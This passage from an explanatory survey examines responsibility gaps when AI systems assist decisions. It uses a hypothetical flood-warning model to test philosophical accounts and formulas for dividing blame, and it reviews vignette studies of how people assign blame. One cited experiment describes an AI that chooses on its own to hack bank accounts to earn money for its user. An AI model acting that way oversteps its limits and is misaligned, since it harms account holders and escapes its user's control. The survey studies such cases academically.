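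Step 2 sets too strict a standard. A cook who knows that one jar in fifty contains peanuts can't predict which guest will fall ill, but he is responsible if he serves all fifty without a warning. Matthias anticipates this reply and says that a statistical fact, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best performance, doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't help assign responsibility. But the knowledge condition does not require a guarantee. Suppose the flood model is wrong in 5% of cases and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrong recommendation in 200 is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. An agency that knows the error rate can be almost certain of a wrong recommendation within the year, and can decide whether one officer at night is enough protection.

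Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the people who approve a system can also be culpable. For example, a car company manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are more hesitant to hold technology developers culpable, because developers have less power over such decisions.

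Step 4 fails for a separate reason. The residents were at home partly because of the output, but also because the city had no second source of river-level data and no rule requiring a call to the supervisor. People chose those arrangements, and they could have seen the risk without predicting the model's output.

Part of the gap remains, because taking a known risk is not always wrong. Simpson and Müller point out that a bridge can collapse without anyone being culpable if everyone took reasonable precautions. They would accept such cases for AI if the failure rate is as low as technology allows and the risk to each person is as small as possible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who discuss this comparison, object that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care with AI, and that engineers should not settle it alone. They note that courts judging medical negligence have moved away from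 relying only on the profession's own opinion.

The dispute hardly matters for a frozen gauge, because checking for an unchanging reading is a basic precaution. A harder case would be a model that retrains every week and has learned to give the upstream gauge less weight after a run of false alarms. The agency is at fault if it used the new version without retesting it, but if it repeated thorough tests and the model passed, there may be nobody to blame. That would be a gap in responsibility, though a much smaller one than Matthias describes.

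### Is anything missing if nobody is to blame?

Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* distinguishes writers who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, writers who accept them without much concern, and writers who are worried. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarises two ways of doubting that the gaps exist. Nyholm compares an AI system to a subordinate, arguing that people can be responsible for what a machine does without controlling its every movement, just as supervisors can be for what their staff do. The comparison supports holding the agency responsible, but it is less convincing for the officer, who could have asked a junior forecaster why he was so calm about the river but could not question the AI system.

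Tigard's denial is more radical. On this view, there is no gap if we can trace responsibility to a human, and if we can't, no one is a fitting target of blame and the demand for one was mistaken from the start. Even if that demand is mistaken, having no one to blame can have bad effects. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that people who can always escape blame have less reason to prevent harm, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and anger may land on a scapegoat. *Responsibility gaps and technology* traces much of the disagreement to older disputes about the "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and gratitude, and treats their significance as still unsettled, so if it is right, better technology will not end the debate.

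Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that much of the confusion comes from treating several problems as one. They distinguish four gaps, all of which could appear in the flood:

| Gap | What is missing | How it could appear in the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Every party has a fair excuse for its own part |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their conduct to each other | The officer can tell a resident only that the screen showed 6% |
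| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain itself to the public | The agency cannot tell the council how the model works, because the developer keeps it secret |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | The engineers regard faulty gauges as the supplier's business |

("Moral accountability" here means answering a why-question, not deserving blame, as it does for Porter and colleagues.)

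Closing one gap can leave the others open. A compensation fund would pay the residents without changing how the engineers see their job. An explanation of the model might help the agency answer the council, yet Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that explainability is neither sufficient nor always necessary to close the gaps. People might understand a complex system only after an accident, too late to prevent it. But a manager can be responsible for using a system he cannot explain if he knew its limits.

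Several of these gaps are older than AI. The problem of many hands arises in any large bureaucracy, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think AI makes it worse by adding contributors and making their contributions harder to see. Discretion also moves from officials who deal with the public to the people who write the software. In the flood, someone at the developer may have chosen the probability at which the screen changes from "do not evacuate" to "evacuate". That choice would have affected what happened to the residents more than anything the officer did in her four minutes, but no resident would know whom to ask about it. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, goes further, arguing that responsibility gaps with AI reduce either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether a collective can be responsible. For the flood, the second question would be whether the agency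 itself is to blame, separately from anyone who works there.

### Too many responsible parties

Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that there is an abundance of responsibility when many people contribute to a harm. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, so a person is responsible if others can reasonably ask her to justify her conduct. In his view, she is answerable if she caused the harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if she was not at fault.

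Kiener's model is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who kills a child through sheer bad luck. If the driver told the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect them. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner: when we fail to do what we had reason to do, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. The driver can no longer avoid hitting the child, and answering to the parents is part of the next best thing.

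In the flood, the supplier, the engineers, the agency and the officer all contributed to the harm, and all had some duty to guard against it. On Kiener's view, each is answerable for the whole outcome, and none can escape by pointing to the others. A small contribution might weaken a party's obligation to answer, but the party remains answerable. (Whether anyone can calculate the size of each contribution is a separate question.)

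Other philosophers reject the starting point. Shoemaker holds that the lorry driver is not answerable, because the accident reflects nothing in his judgement. Kiener calls his argument an inference to the best explanation rather than a conclusive argument. Even if it succeeds, it does not narrow the culpability gap, because all four parties could truthfully tell the residents "I did my best". The residents would still benefit, because four honest accounts together would probably reveal the frozen gauge, while the officer's alone would not.

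### Might some gaps be welcome?

Danaher questions whether we should always want someone to be responsible. His concern is tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one of them unmet. A doctor with two patients and one ventilator faces such a choice. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice isn't tragic, by handing it to somebody else, or by making it and living with the guilt. Handing the choice to another person moves the distress to her, whereas a machine feels no distress. Danaher argues that using a machine to avoid the distress works only if we accept that nobody will be responsible for the machine's choice.

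Di Nucci objects that people who delegate a decision remain fully responsible for it. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget and the result is bad, they are as responsible as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless even if the resulting choice is not, as when two parties in a dispute sensibly turn to an arbitrator. A more practical worry is "agency laundering", in which an organisation hides its part in a decision behind a complex system. Danaher accepts this danger and wants people to discuss openly whether a choice really is tragic before anyone delegates it. He also suggests insurance funds to compensate people for unexpected harm.

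Danaher's argument might apply if the city had buses for only one of two districts in equal danger. It doesn't excuse the decision at 02:10, which was a mistake about the river. Nobody would have felt torn between two obligations if the reading had been correct. Danaher also limits the argument to systems we have reason to believe are reliable, and the city had no such reason for a model it had never tested with a failed gauge.

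### The operator as a crumple zone

Danaher also warns that a rush to find a responsible person can lead to scapegoating. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this happens. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident over which she had limited control, and this protects the technological system.

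Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the pumps that had started automatically, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Reporters gave less attention to the control room's design, the managers who had ignored trouble with the plant's filters, and cost-cutting in valve testing.

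The full tank was misleading in much the same way as the frozen gauge. The operators read it correctly and drew a reasonable but false conclusion. Still, the presidential commission that investigated the accident had a point when it wrote that human failures had turned a minor incident into a major one. Elish agrees that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that people treated those actions in isolation.

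Calling an operator a crumple zone therefore doesn't show that she is innocent. The term means that she takes more blame than she deserves, so one first has to work out how much she deserves. If the duty officer heard the report of water on the road and ignored it, she deserves some criticism. She would still be a crumple zone if the city dismissed her and kept using the model without a check for frozen gauges.

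### Meaningful human control

Writers on autonomous weapons introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" for the control that people should keep over such systems. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave a philosophical account of it in 2018, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply to responsibility gaps. An engineer might say that a person controls a machine if what she does reliably affects what it does. The duty officer had control in this sense, since the recommendation took effect only if she accepted it. Meaningful control has two further conditions, tracking and tracing.

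Tracking requires the whole arrangement of people, machines and rules to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. The agency's reason for having a flood service was to move people out of danger, and the relevant fact was a rising river. After 23:40 the model's estimate no longer depended on the river at that gauge, so this part of the arrangement did not track the danger. People can make up for a machine's limits, and the fire crew did notice the water, but no procedure ensured that their message would affect the decision. The rule about calling the supervisor was another failure. It made the arrangement more responsive to the cost of buses than to the danger of drowning, because it added a check against a needless evacuation but none against a disastrous decision to stay.

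Tracing requires that, for each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing or using the system knows enough about what it can and can't do, understands that others may legitimately hold her responsible for its behaviour, and is able to live up to that role. The engineers may have known about the missing check, but they did not expect to answer for evacuations. The head of the agency did expect to, but knew nothing about the check. The officer could hardly live up to her role with what the agency had told her. No one person both knew enough and accepted responsibility, so the tracing condition failed.

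The city can use this diagnosis to decide what to fix before the next flood. One person should have both the knowledge and the role, and messages from the street should be able to affect the decision. The diagnosis is less useful for judging the decision made in the last flood. If tracing failed, the theory seems to imply that nobody was in a position to answer for that decision. A defender can reply that whoever put the system to use without meeting the conditions is responsible for that failure. Even so, the conditions leave open how much knowledge is enough and whose reasons should prevail when the agency's budget and the residents' safety conflict.

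### An overseer who can fairly answer, and the people she answers to

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person overseeing an AI system is morally responsible if they have self-control, sufficient knowledge and the power to change the outcome. These are three of their four conditions for effective oversight. The fourth is having intentions that fit the role, so they describe an effective overseer as a morally responsible person with fitting intentions.

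The formula limits when an organisation can blame its operators for ineffective oversight. Suppose the agency admits that the officer was an ineffective safeguard because she could not see the river data. She then lacked sufficient knowledge, so by the same test she was not responsible for missing the error. The agency can blame her only if she had the power, knowledge and self-control to do better and didn't care to. An exception seems necessary if she had switched off the radio to get some peace, because she would have caused her own ignorance and could be responsible for that earlier choice.

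Responsibility can also be shared. If the agency had power, knowledge and control regarding the same risk, Sterz and colleagues would count both it and the officer as responsible. They treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree and list conditions that help or hinder it. Training with deliberate system errors can help. Exhaustion hinders it, as do conflicting roles, such as having to keep evacuation costs down while checking a model that advises against evacuation. Having to explain her decisions may make the officer more attentive, but if she has to file a report only when she overrules the model, she may let wrong recommendations pass.

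Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that the debate on human oversight usually focuses on the professional operator and neglects the person affected by the decision. Even when a doctor or caseworker exercises sound judgement with AI support, Ji holds, the person subject to that judgement should still have room to understand, question and reshape the decision. Ji also calls for "counterfactual reparation": acknowledging the alternatives that people lost when an AI-mediated decision failed them, and repairing that loss.

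Ji is mainly concerned with choices that shape a life, such as a career, where there is time to reflect. A warning system that waited for every resident's view at 02:10 would be useless. But Ji's criticism does identify a loss that the operator's conditions of control and knowledge miss. The residents didn't know that anyone had made a decision about them, because "do not evacuate" meant they received no message. Some would have had time to leave, and they lost that alternative. The city could have sent them the 6% estimate and the latest river levels and let them judge for themselves. It would then have to avoid blaming residents who trusted the figure and went back to sleep.

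## Can each party's share of responsibility be calculated?

After the flood, the city council may want to know how much each party contributed to the harm. Some courts divide fault by percentages, and researchers have proposed formulas that could help. Most of these formulas measure causal responsibility, which is how much difference someone's conduct made to the outcome. They do not account for whether the person had enough control and knowledge to deserve blame.

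### Counting the changes needed

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start with an election among 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, any one of the six could have changed the result. If the vote is 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before one person's vote could decide it. A party's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that party. Each of the winner's voters therefore has a degree of 1 in the 6–5 vote and 1/6 in the 11–0 vote. Anyone who was not a cause of the result has a degree of 0.

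Suppose the city evacuates a district only if the model issues an alert and the officer approves it. On the night of the flood, the model issues no alert and the officer gives no approval. Her approval would have led to an evacuation only with one other change, an alert, so *k* is 1 and her degree of responsibility is 1/2. The missing alert also has a degree of 1/2, by the same reasoning. Now suppose either an alert or an order from the officer would have been enough. Each could have led to an evacuation without any other change, so *k* is 0 and both have a degree of 1.

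These degrees add up to 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, so they are not shares of a fixed total. If the agency required five separate approvals and received none, each approver would have a degree of only 1/5, even though requiring so many approvals made an evacuation less likely. The formula would leave out the agency's part in this unless the investigator included the choice of procedure as a cause.

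In the flood as first described, the officer could reject the recommendation and would presumably have accepted a correct one. If a working gauge, a check for frozen inputs and a rejection by the officer would each have been enough to get the residents out in time, all three failures have a degree of 1, and the formula cannot rank them.

The result also depends on how the investigator models the events. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If the model includes only who threw, each child's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit, Billy's degree is 0 and Suzy's can be 1.

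A similar choice arises when evacuation needs both an alert and an approval. The calculation above treated the officer's decision as independent of the model. If she would have approved any alert, an alert alone would have led to an evacuation, so the missing alert's degree of responsibility is 1, while her degree stays at 1/2. The record of that night can't show how she would have responded to an alert she never received. Her responses to earlier alerts would be better evidence.

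### Adding what the party believed

Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed before acting. This is the average of its degrees of responsibility in the situations it thought possible, weighted by the probability it gave each one. In their example, one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

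Suppose the duty officer could have ordered an evacuation herself and believed the screen's 6% estimate. Her degree of responsibility is 1 if the district floods and 0 if it stays dry, because a dry district suffers no harm. Her degree of blame is 0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × 0 = 0.06. If she heard the fire crew's message, and it should have raised her estimate to 40%, her degree of blame relative to that estimate is 0.40.

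The formula works with either estimate, so somebody has to choose one. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if it is calculated from what he believed, but high if it is calculated from what he would have known had he read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. A lawyer would argue about which beliefs to use, and that question has to be settled before the degree of blame can be calculated.

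A degree of 0.06 also does not show that accepting the recommendation was right. A 6% risk of flooding may justify an evacuation if buses are waiting nearby, but not if travelling by road is more dangerous than staying. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, though they accept that moral questions seem to require both. They also suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their degree of responsibility.

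### How much the officer adds to the output

Douer and Meyer (2018) object in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* that 1/(*k* + 1) applies only to one known set of actions and one outcome. A designer needs to know how much a person will contribute on average, over many uncertain events. Douer and Meyer measure this contribution using entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, expressed in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event whose result is certain has an entropy of 0. The formula is *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible result.

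For an officer who makes the final decision, the measure is:

share = *H*(action given the recommendation) / *H*(action)

The denominator is how uncertain her decision is before anyone sees the recommendation, and the numerator is how uncertain it remains afterwards. Her share is 0 if she always follows the screen, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if her decisions have no connection with it.

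Suppose half of the recommendations are "evacuate" and half are "do not evacuate", and the officer follows 90% of each kind. Her actions are also evenly split, so *H*(action) is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, the remaining entropy is:

−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469

Her share is therefore about 0.47. If she follows 99% of each kind, the two terms are 0.014 and 0.066, and her share is about 0.08.

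The officer's share depends on how common each kind of recommendation is, not only on the percentage she rejects. The officer who rejects 10 of 200 recommendations has a share of 0.29 if there are 100 of each kind and she rejects 5 of each. If only 20 say "evacuate", and she rejects 1 of those and 9 of the other 180, her share is 0.49. She rejects 5% of each kind in both cases, so comparing two officers' shares can be misleading if their districts flood at different rates.

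Douer and Meyer show that, when person and machine have the same goals, a rational person's share of responsibility falls as the machine gets better or the person gets worse. In their main numerical example, it drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects. They also find that, ignoring the time available, a person who must approve each action can have the same share as one who can only stop it. Requiring a human to approve every recommendation therefore doesn't guarantee that the human will contribute much.

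### Calculated and perceived responsibility

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer tested the model on 60 students who acted as quality inspectors. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed an automated system's verdict. The task was harder for half of the students, and every student worked with both a less accurate and a more accurate system. In the table, the calculated share is that of a perfectly rational person, and the measured share comes from what the students did. The students also rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

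| Students | System | Calculated share | Measured share | Perceived contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | More accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| More accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| More accurate | More accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The largest gap, between 12% and 46%, arose because the less accurate students overestimated their own ability. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. Their larger share of responsibility came from worse decisions, so an organisation that tries to raise its operators' share may get more errors.

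In a second experiment, 30 students did the harder version with two accurate systems. One of these showed a red light so readily that only 51% of its red lights were correct. The calculated share was 73% with this system and 12% with the other, and the measured shares were 85% and 43%. Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the average measured share correlated very strongly with both the calculated share (0.98) and the perceived contribution (0.94). But a correlation between six averages can hide large errors, such as the 34-point gap in the table, and it doesn't show that individuals judge their own contribution well. The students' perceptions depended most on how good they thought the system was. The students were mostly engineering undergraduates, and the task was simple and gave immediate feedback.

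*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a full milk tank is empty. If the operator then starts the cleaning process, detergent ruins the milk. Alerts that a tank is empty are correct 99.975% of the time, while operators thought their own judgment of a tank's state was correct about 90% of the time. Even when an operator suspects that the tank is full despite the alert, there is a 99.775% chance that it is empty. Walking over to check an empty tank costs 750 shekels in lost production, and cleaning a full one costs 5,040. For a suspicious operator, the expected cost is therefore about 748 shekels for checking and 11 for cleaning. The best policy is always to follow the alert, which makes the operator's calculated share of responsibility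 zero.

The researchers told five employees about an incident in which an operator followed a false alert and 2,000 litres of milk were lost. A control-room operator thought the operator in the story had little responsibility. The shift supervisor held that operator fully responsible, and the other three largely agreed with the supervisor. The researchers interviewed only one person per job, so they can't separate the effect of the job from personal opinion.

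The supervisor had a point that the calculation missed. In the story, the operator could have called the shift manager, who had filled the tank half an hour earlier. The calculation compared cleaning only with a 15-minute walk. By the researchers' figures, a call that settled the matter would have been worth up to about 11 shekels to a suspicious operator. The result of zero therefore depends partly on which alternatives the researchers considered. Similarly, an inquiry into the flood would reach a different answer if it considered only "accept" and "reject" and left out the officer's option of asking the fire crew to look at the river.

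### Measures for a single decision

In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) accept that their entropy measure is not feasible for a single past event. They propose two other measures. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person, and the other scores how reasonable the action was, given that information.

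In their example, an alert system reports a danger. The probability that the danger is real is 72% based on the alert alone and 1% based on the person's own observation alone. Combining the two correctly gives 8%. The information share depends on how far this combined estimate is from each of the other two. On the scale they use, it is 0.58 from the system's estimate and 0.16 from the person's, so the person's share is 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.16), or about 79%. She ignores the alert, and the danger turns out to be real. Ignoring the alert had an expected value of 7.6 points, compared with −8.4 for obeying it, so her decision gets the top reasonableness score of 1 despite the loss. An inquiry could therefore find that a person supplied most of the information behind a wrong decision and still acted sensibly.

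However, the reasonableness score changes with the units used, because it is *e* raised to the power of the expected value of the chosen action minus that of the best one. Suppose the duty officer should have put the flood risk at 40%, and the agency assigns a loss of 1 to a needless evacuation and 10 to leaving people at home in a flood. Staying has an expected loss of 4 and evacuating 0.6, so the decision to stay scores *e*^−3.4, or 0.03. If the agency expresses the same losses as 0.1 and 1, the score is 0.71. An organisation that wants to use this measure should fix the scale before an accident, when nobody knows whom the choice of scale will favour.

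### Recent methods for human-AI decisions

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, study systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a person. For each error, they ask whether the person working alone would have made it too. If not, they call the error avoidable and assign it to the AI and whoever designed the referral rule. If so, they call it inevitable and assign it to the person if the AI referred the case, and otherwise to the AI and the designer.

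Qi, Schölkopf and Jin tried this on chest X-rays, using a weaker image model as the AI and a stronger one in place of a doctor. Of the 158 errors, 73 were avoidable and 85 were inevitable, meaning they would have occurred even with a referral. The AI had referred only 2 of the inevitable ones, so the "doctor" was responsible for those 2 errors, and the AI and the designer for the other 156. They assign the 83 inevitable errors that were not referred to the AI and the designer on the grounds that a responsible AI should always consider asking for help. That may be a good rule for designers, but it is a judgement about duties that causal analysis alone does not support.

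Applying this method to the flood would require knowing what the officer would have done without the model. Because the model passed every case to her, the method would also, oddly, assign the error to an officer who would have missed the rising river anyway and excuse one who would have noticed it.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a stricter test, under which a person is responsible only if she could have prevented the outcome whatever others did. If evacuation needs both an alert and an approval, neither is sufficient, so nobody is responsible under this test, whereas Chockler and Halpern's formula gives 1/2 to each. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, find the same kind of gap with two factories that each hold a stock of pollutant. When neither factory can prevent the harm alone, neither is responsible, even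 if both release their stock.

Other researchers keep the idea of degrees of responsibility. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends it to agents with different capabilities, which might weigh a shorter journey against a penalty for causing a collision. *CAM* (2026) uses a related measure to find which features matter most when several AI agents write software together. Nobody can rerun the night of the flood with one thing changed, as engineers can with software, so the closest substitute would be a simulation with a frozen gauge.

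### What the measures miss, and what they need from a log

Suppose two officers follow every recommendation for a year. One compares each with the river curve and the radio reports and finds no reason to disagree, while the other clicks "accept" without looking. Both have an information-based share of 0. An officer who did the opposite of every recommendation would too, because anyone could predict her actions perfectly from the screen. Like the rate of agreement, the measure doesn't depend on the true state of the river, so it can't show whether an officer rejected the recommendations that were wrong.

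The information-based measure also divides the contribution only between a person and a machine. If the officer's share is 0.08, the other 0.92 includes the supplier's gauges and the agency's choice of model as well as the developer's work. Causal share does not measure culpability either, because an officer with a share of 0 may have neglected her job.

The methods need quite different records:

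| Measure | Data required |
|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | What each party did, which actions could have started an evacuation, and how each party would have responded to the others |
| Degree of blame | The same, plus what the party saw and knew beforehand, or should have known |
| Information-based share | Many pairs of recommendation and final action from a period in which the model and working conditions stayed the same |
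| Single-event measures | The output, the model's error rates, the officer's own observations and the value of each possible result |
| Comparison with a person working alone | The decision the person would have made without the AI |

With one detailed log entry and the agency's procedures, an investigator can get much of the information needed to calculate the degree of responsibility. The information-based share cannot be calculated from a single entry, because the entry contains only one recommendation and one action. With no variation in either, both entropies are 0 and the formula becomes 0/0.

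Even a year's log may have too few entries. Suppose an officer follows 99% of recommendations in the long run, and the log has 100 of each kind. There is a 13% chance that she rejects none of the 200, which would make her share 0. If she rejects two of each kind, her share is 0.14. If the developer updates the model in June, an auditor has to calculate her share separately for each half of the year, with only about 100 entries in each.

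## Whom do people blame?

After the flood, the duty officer's colleagues, the residents and perhaps a jury will judge her by what seems fair to them, and few will use a formula. Researchers study such judgements mostly with vignettes, short invented stories that participants read before rating the people and systems involved. Researchers change one detail of the story and keep the rest the same to measure how much that detail affects blame. The results look contradictory at first, because working with an AI system reduces the blame a person receives in some experiments and increases it in others.

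### How responsible operators feel

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second flights in which the drone got into trouble. The video then stopped, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group. In the tenth flight the drone crashed whatever the participant did, and participants then filled in a questionnaire.

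Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than those in every other group. They also felt they knew less and had contributed less to the crash. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly.

Nobody could have prevented the final crash, so people with two or more actions felt responsible for something that none of their options would have changed. They didn't know this, but it suggests that the feeling depends on having an apparent choice, and a useless second button might be enough to produce it. Faas and colleagues warn designers against this kind of pseudo-choice. They also found that restricting the options improved decisions, and so made the drone safer, only when a single action was left, but overseers with a single action also felt less responsible.

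It is less clear whether participants blamed the AI instead. The paper's abstract describes their ratings of the AI as unchanged, but its results section reports a significant difference between the group with one action and the group with six. Ratings of the developer did not differ. The participants were also novices, and no real drone crashed.

A questionnaire may also miss what people feel at the moment they act. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, separate the immediate feeling of having caused something from the judgement a person reaches on reflection. They estimated the feeling from people's sense of time, because an action and its effect seem closer together to someone who caused the effect on purpose. In two experiments, people instructed a computer to act, and its action had a further outcome. Participants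 showed the time effect for the computer's action but not for the outcome. On reflection, they judged that they had caused the outcome if it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific. If the same holds for accepting a recommendation, which the researchers did not test, the duty officer might have little feeling of causing the outcome at 02:14 and still hold herself responsible when an investigator asks.

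### An error shared with an AI

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with 1,801 participants. In every story, a team of two processed bank loans. One member was a person, either the participant or somebody else, and the other was an AI system or a second employee. An investigation found that the team had made a mistake, but nothing in the story indicated which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more responsibility for the person.

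| The team's mistake | Whom participants judged | Partner was human | Partner was AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (study 1) | Themselves | 40.8 | 47.8 | 7.0 |
| Falsified client finances (study 2) | Someone else | 51.4 | 64.6 | 13.2 |
| Filing error (study 2) | Someone else | 53.8 | 65.0 | 11.1 |
| Loans that clients could not repay (study 3) | Themselves | 48.5 | 58.9 | 10.4 |
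| Discrimination (study 4) | Someone else | 55.1 | 64.1 | 9.0 |
| Discrimination (study 4) | Themselves | 45.3 | 55.6 | 10.3 |

(For the falsified finances, the paper's overview gives 65.6 and a difference of 14 points. The 64.6 in its text fits the other calculations better.)

The person therefore received 7 to 13 more points when the partner was an AI, but not always most of the responsibility. In the first study, participants with an AI partner put their own share at 47.8, slightly under half.

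Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is autonomy. Participants saw the AI as less free to choose than a human colleague, so they assumed the person had the discretion. In the second study, this perception accounted statistically for 5.3 points of the average 12.2-point effect. That calculation relies on a correlation between two ratings by the same people, so it supports the explanation without proving it. Neither a threat to participants' self-worth nor their belief that the AI lacked a mind explained the effect. The researchers did not preregister the studies, and all four stories were about bank lending.

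*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* seems to report the opposite. Its 300 participants read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement and rated responsibility on a seven-point scale. As AI involvement increased, ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87, and ratings of the AI's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76.

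Both results can be right because the comparisons differ. Nyilasy and colleagues replaced a human partner with an AI and kept the job the same. In the legal story, the AI remained but the human had a smaller job, with less authority and fewer chances to intervene. A person who does less will usually seem less responsible, whether a human or an AI does the rest.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied who made the harmful choice. When a user told an AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user only asked for money and the AI decided to hack the accounts, the ratings were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no difference to the ratings.

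The researchers then swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a person decided to hack the accounts. The person's blame was 94 and the AI's about 26. Whoever chose the crime received more blame in both cases, but a person who chose it received about 20 points more than an AI that did. This may explain the results from the bank teams. Participants there had no information about who made the mistake, so they could not blame the one who chose badly and may have relied only on their tendency to hold people to a higher standard.

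*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) reports three studies in which participants judged crashes and gave machine drivers substantial blame, often as much as they gave human drivers in the same role.

Carro and Lagnado also added a developer who had skipped security tests or ignored their results. Participants saw the developer as a major cause and lowered their ratings of the user, while their ratings of the AI barely changed. So the duty officer may look worse in the city's inquiry simply because the flood report doesn't mention that the developer left out a check for frozen gauges.

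### When jurors can't blame the AI

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 US adults to act as jurors in two of four cases involving generative AI, such as a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

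Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 36% assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. Participants faulted the AI more often when the deploying company had contributed to the harm (37% and 40% of answers in two cases) than when it had not (10% and 16%).

Three participants who began with the same percentages show what could happen next:

| Allocation | Victim | Deploying company | User | AI |
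|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| One gave the AI's share to the company | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| One spread it in proportion to the other shares | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| One moved blame to the victim and the user | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" to mean that the AI's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user. Leakage occurred in 71 of 97 answers (73%) if the company should have absorbed the whole share, and in 26 of 95 (27%) if spreading it in proportion is acceptable.

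The higher figure depends on a view about who ought to answer for an AI system, which the researchers do not fully endorse. The lower figure is better evidence that people actively move blame towards users and victims. But every participant learned that the AI could not bear fault, so no group answered twice without learning this. Some of the changes may therefore only reflect people answering slightly differently the second time.

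Participants later used a live calculator that showed how rules for dividing fault would convert their percentages into compensation. Few revised their answers enough to move the case across a legal threshold.

In the flood, the duty officer is the user and the residents are the victims. A juror who first assigns 15% of the blame to the flood model has to reassign that share, and some of it may go to the officer or to residents who stayed in bed. The officer could then become a moral crumple zone even if no one intends to protect the developer.

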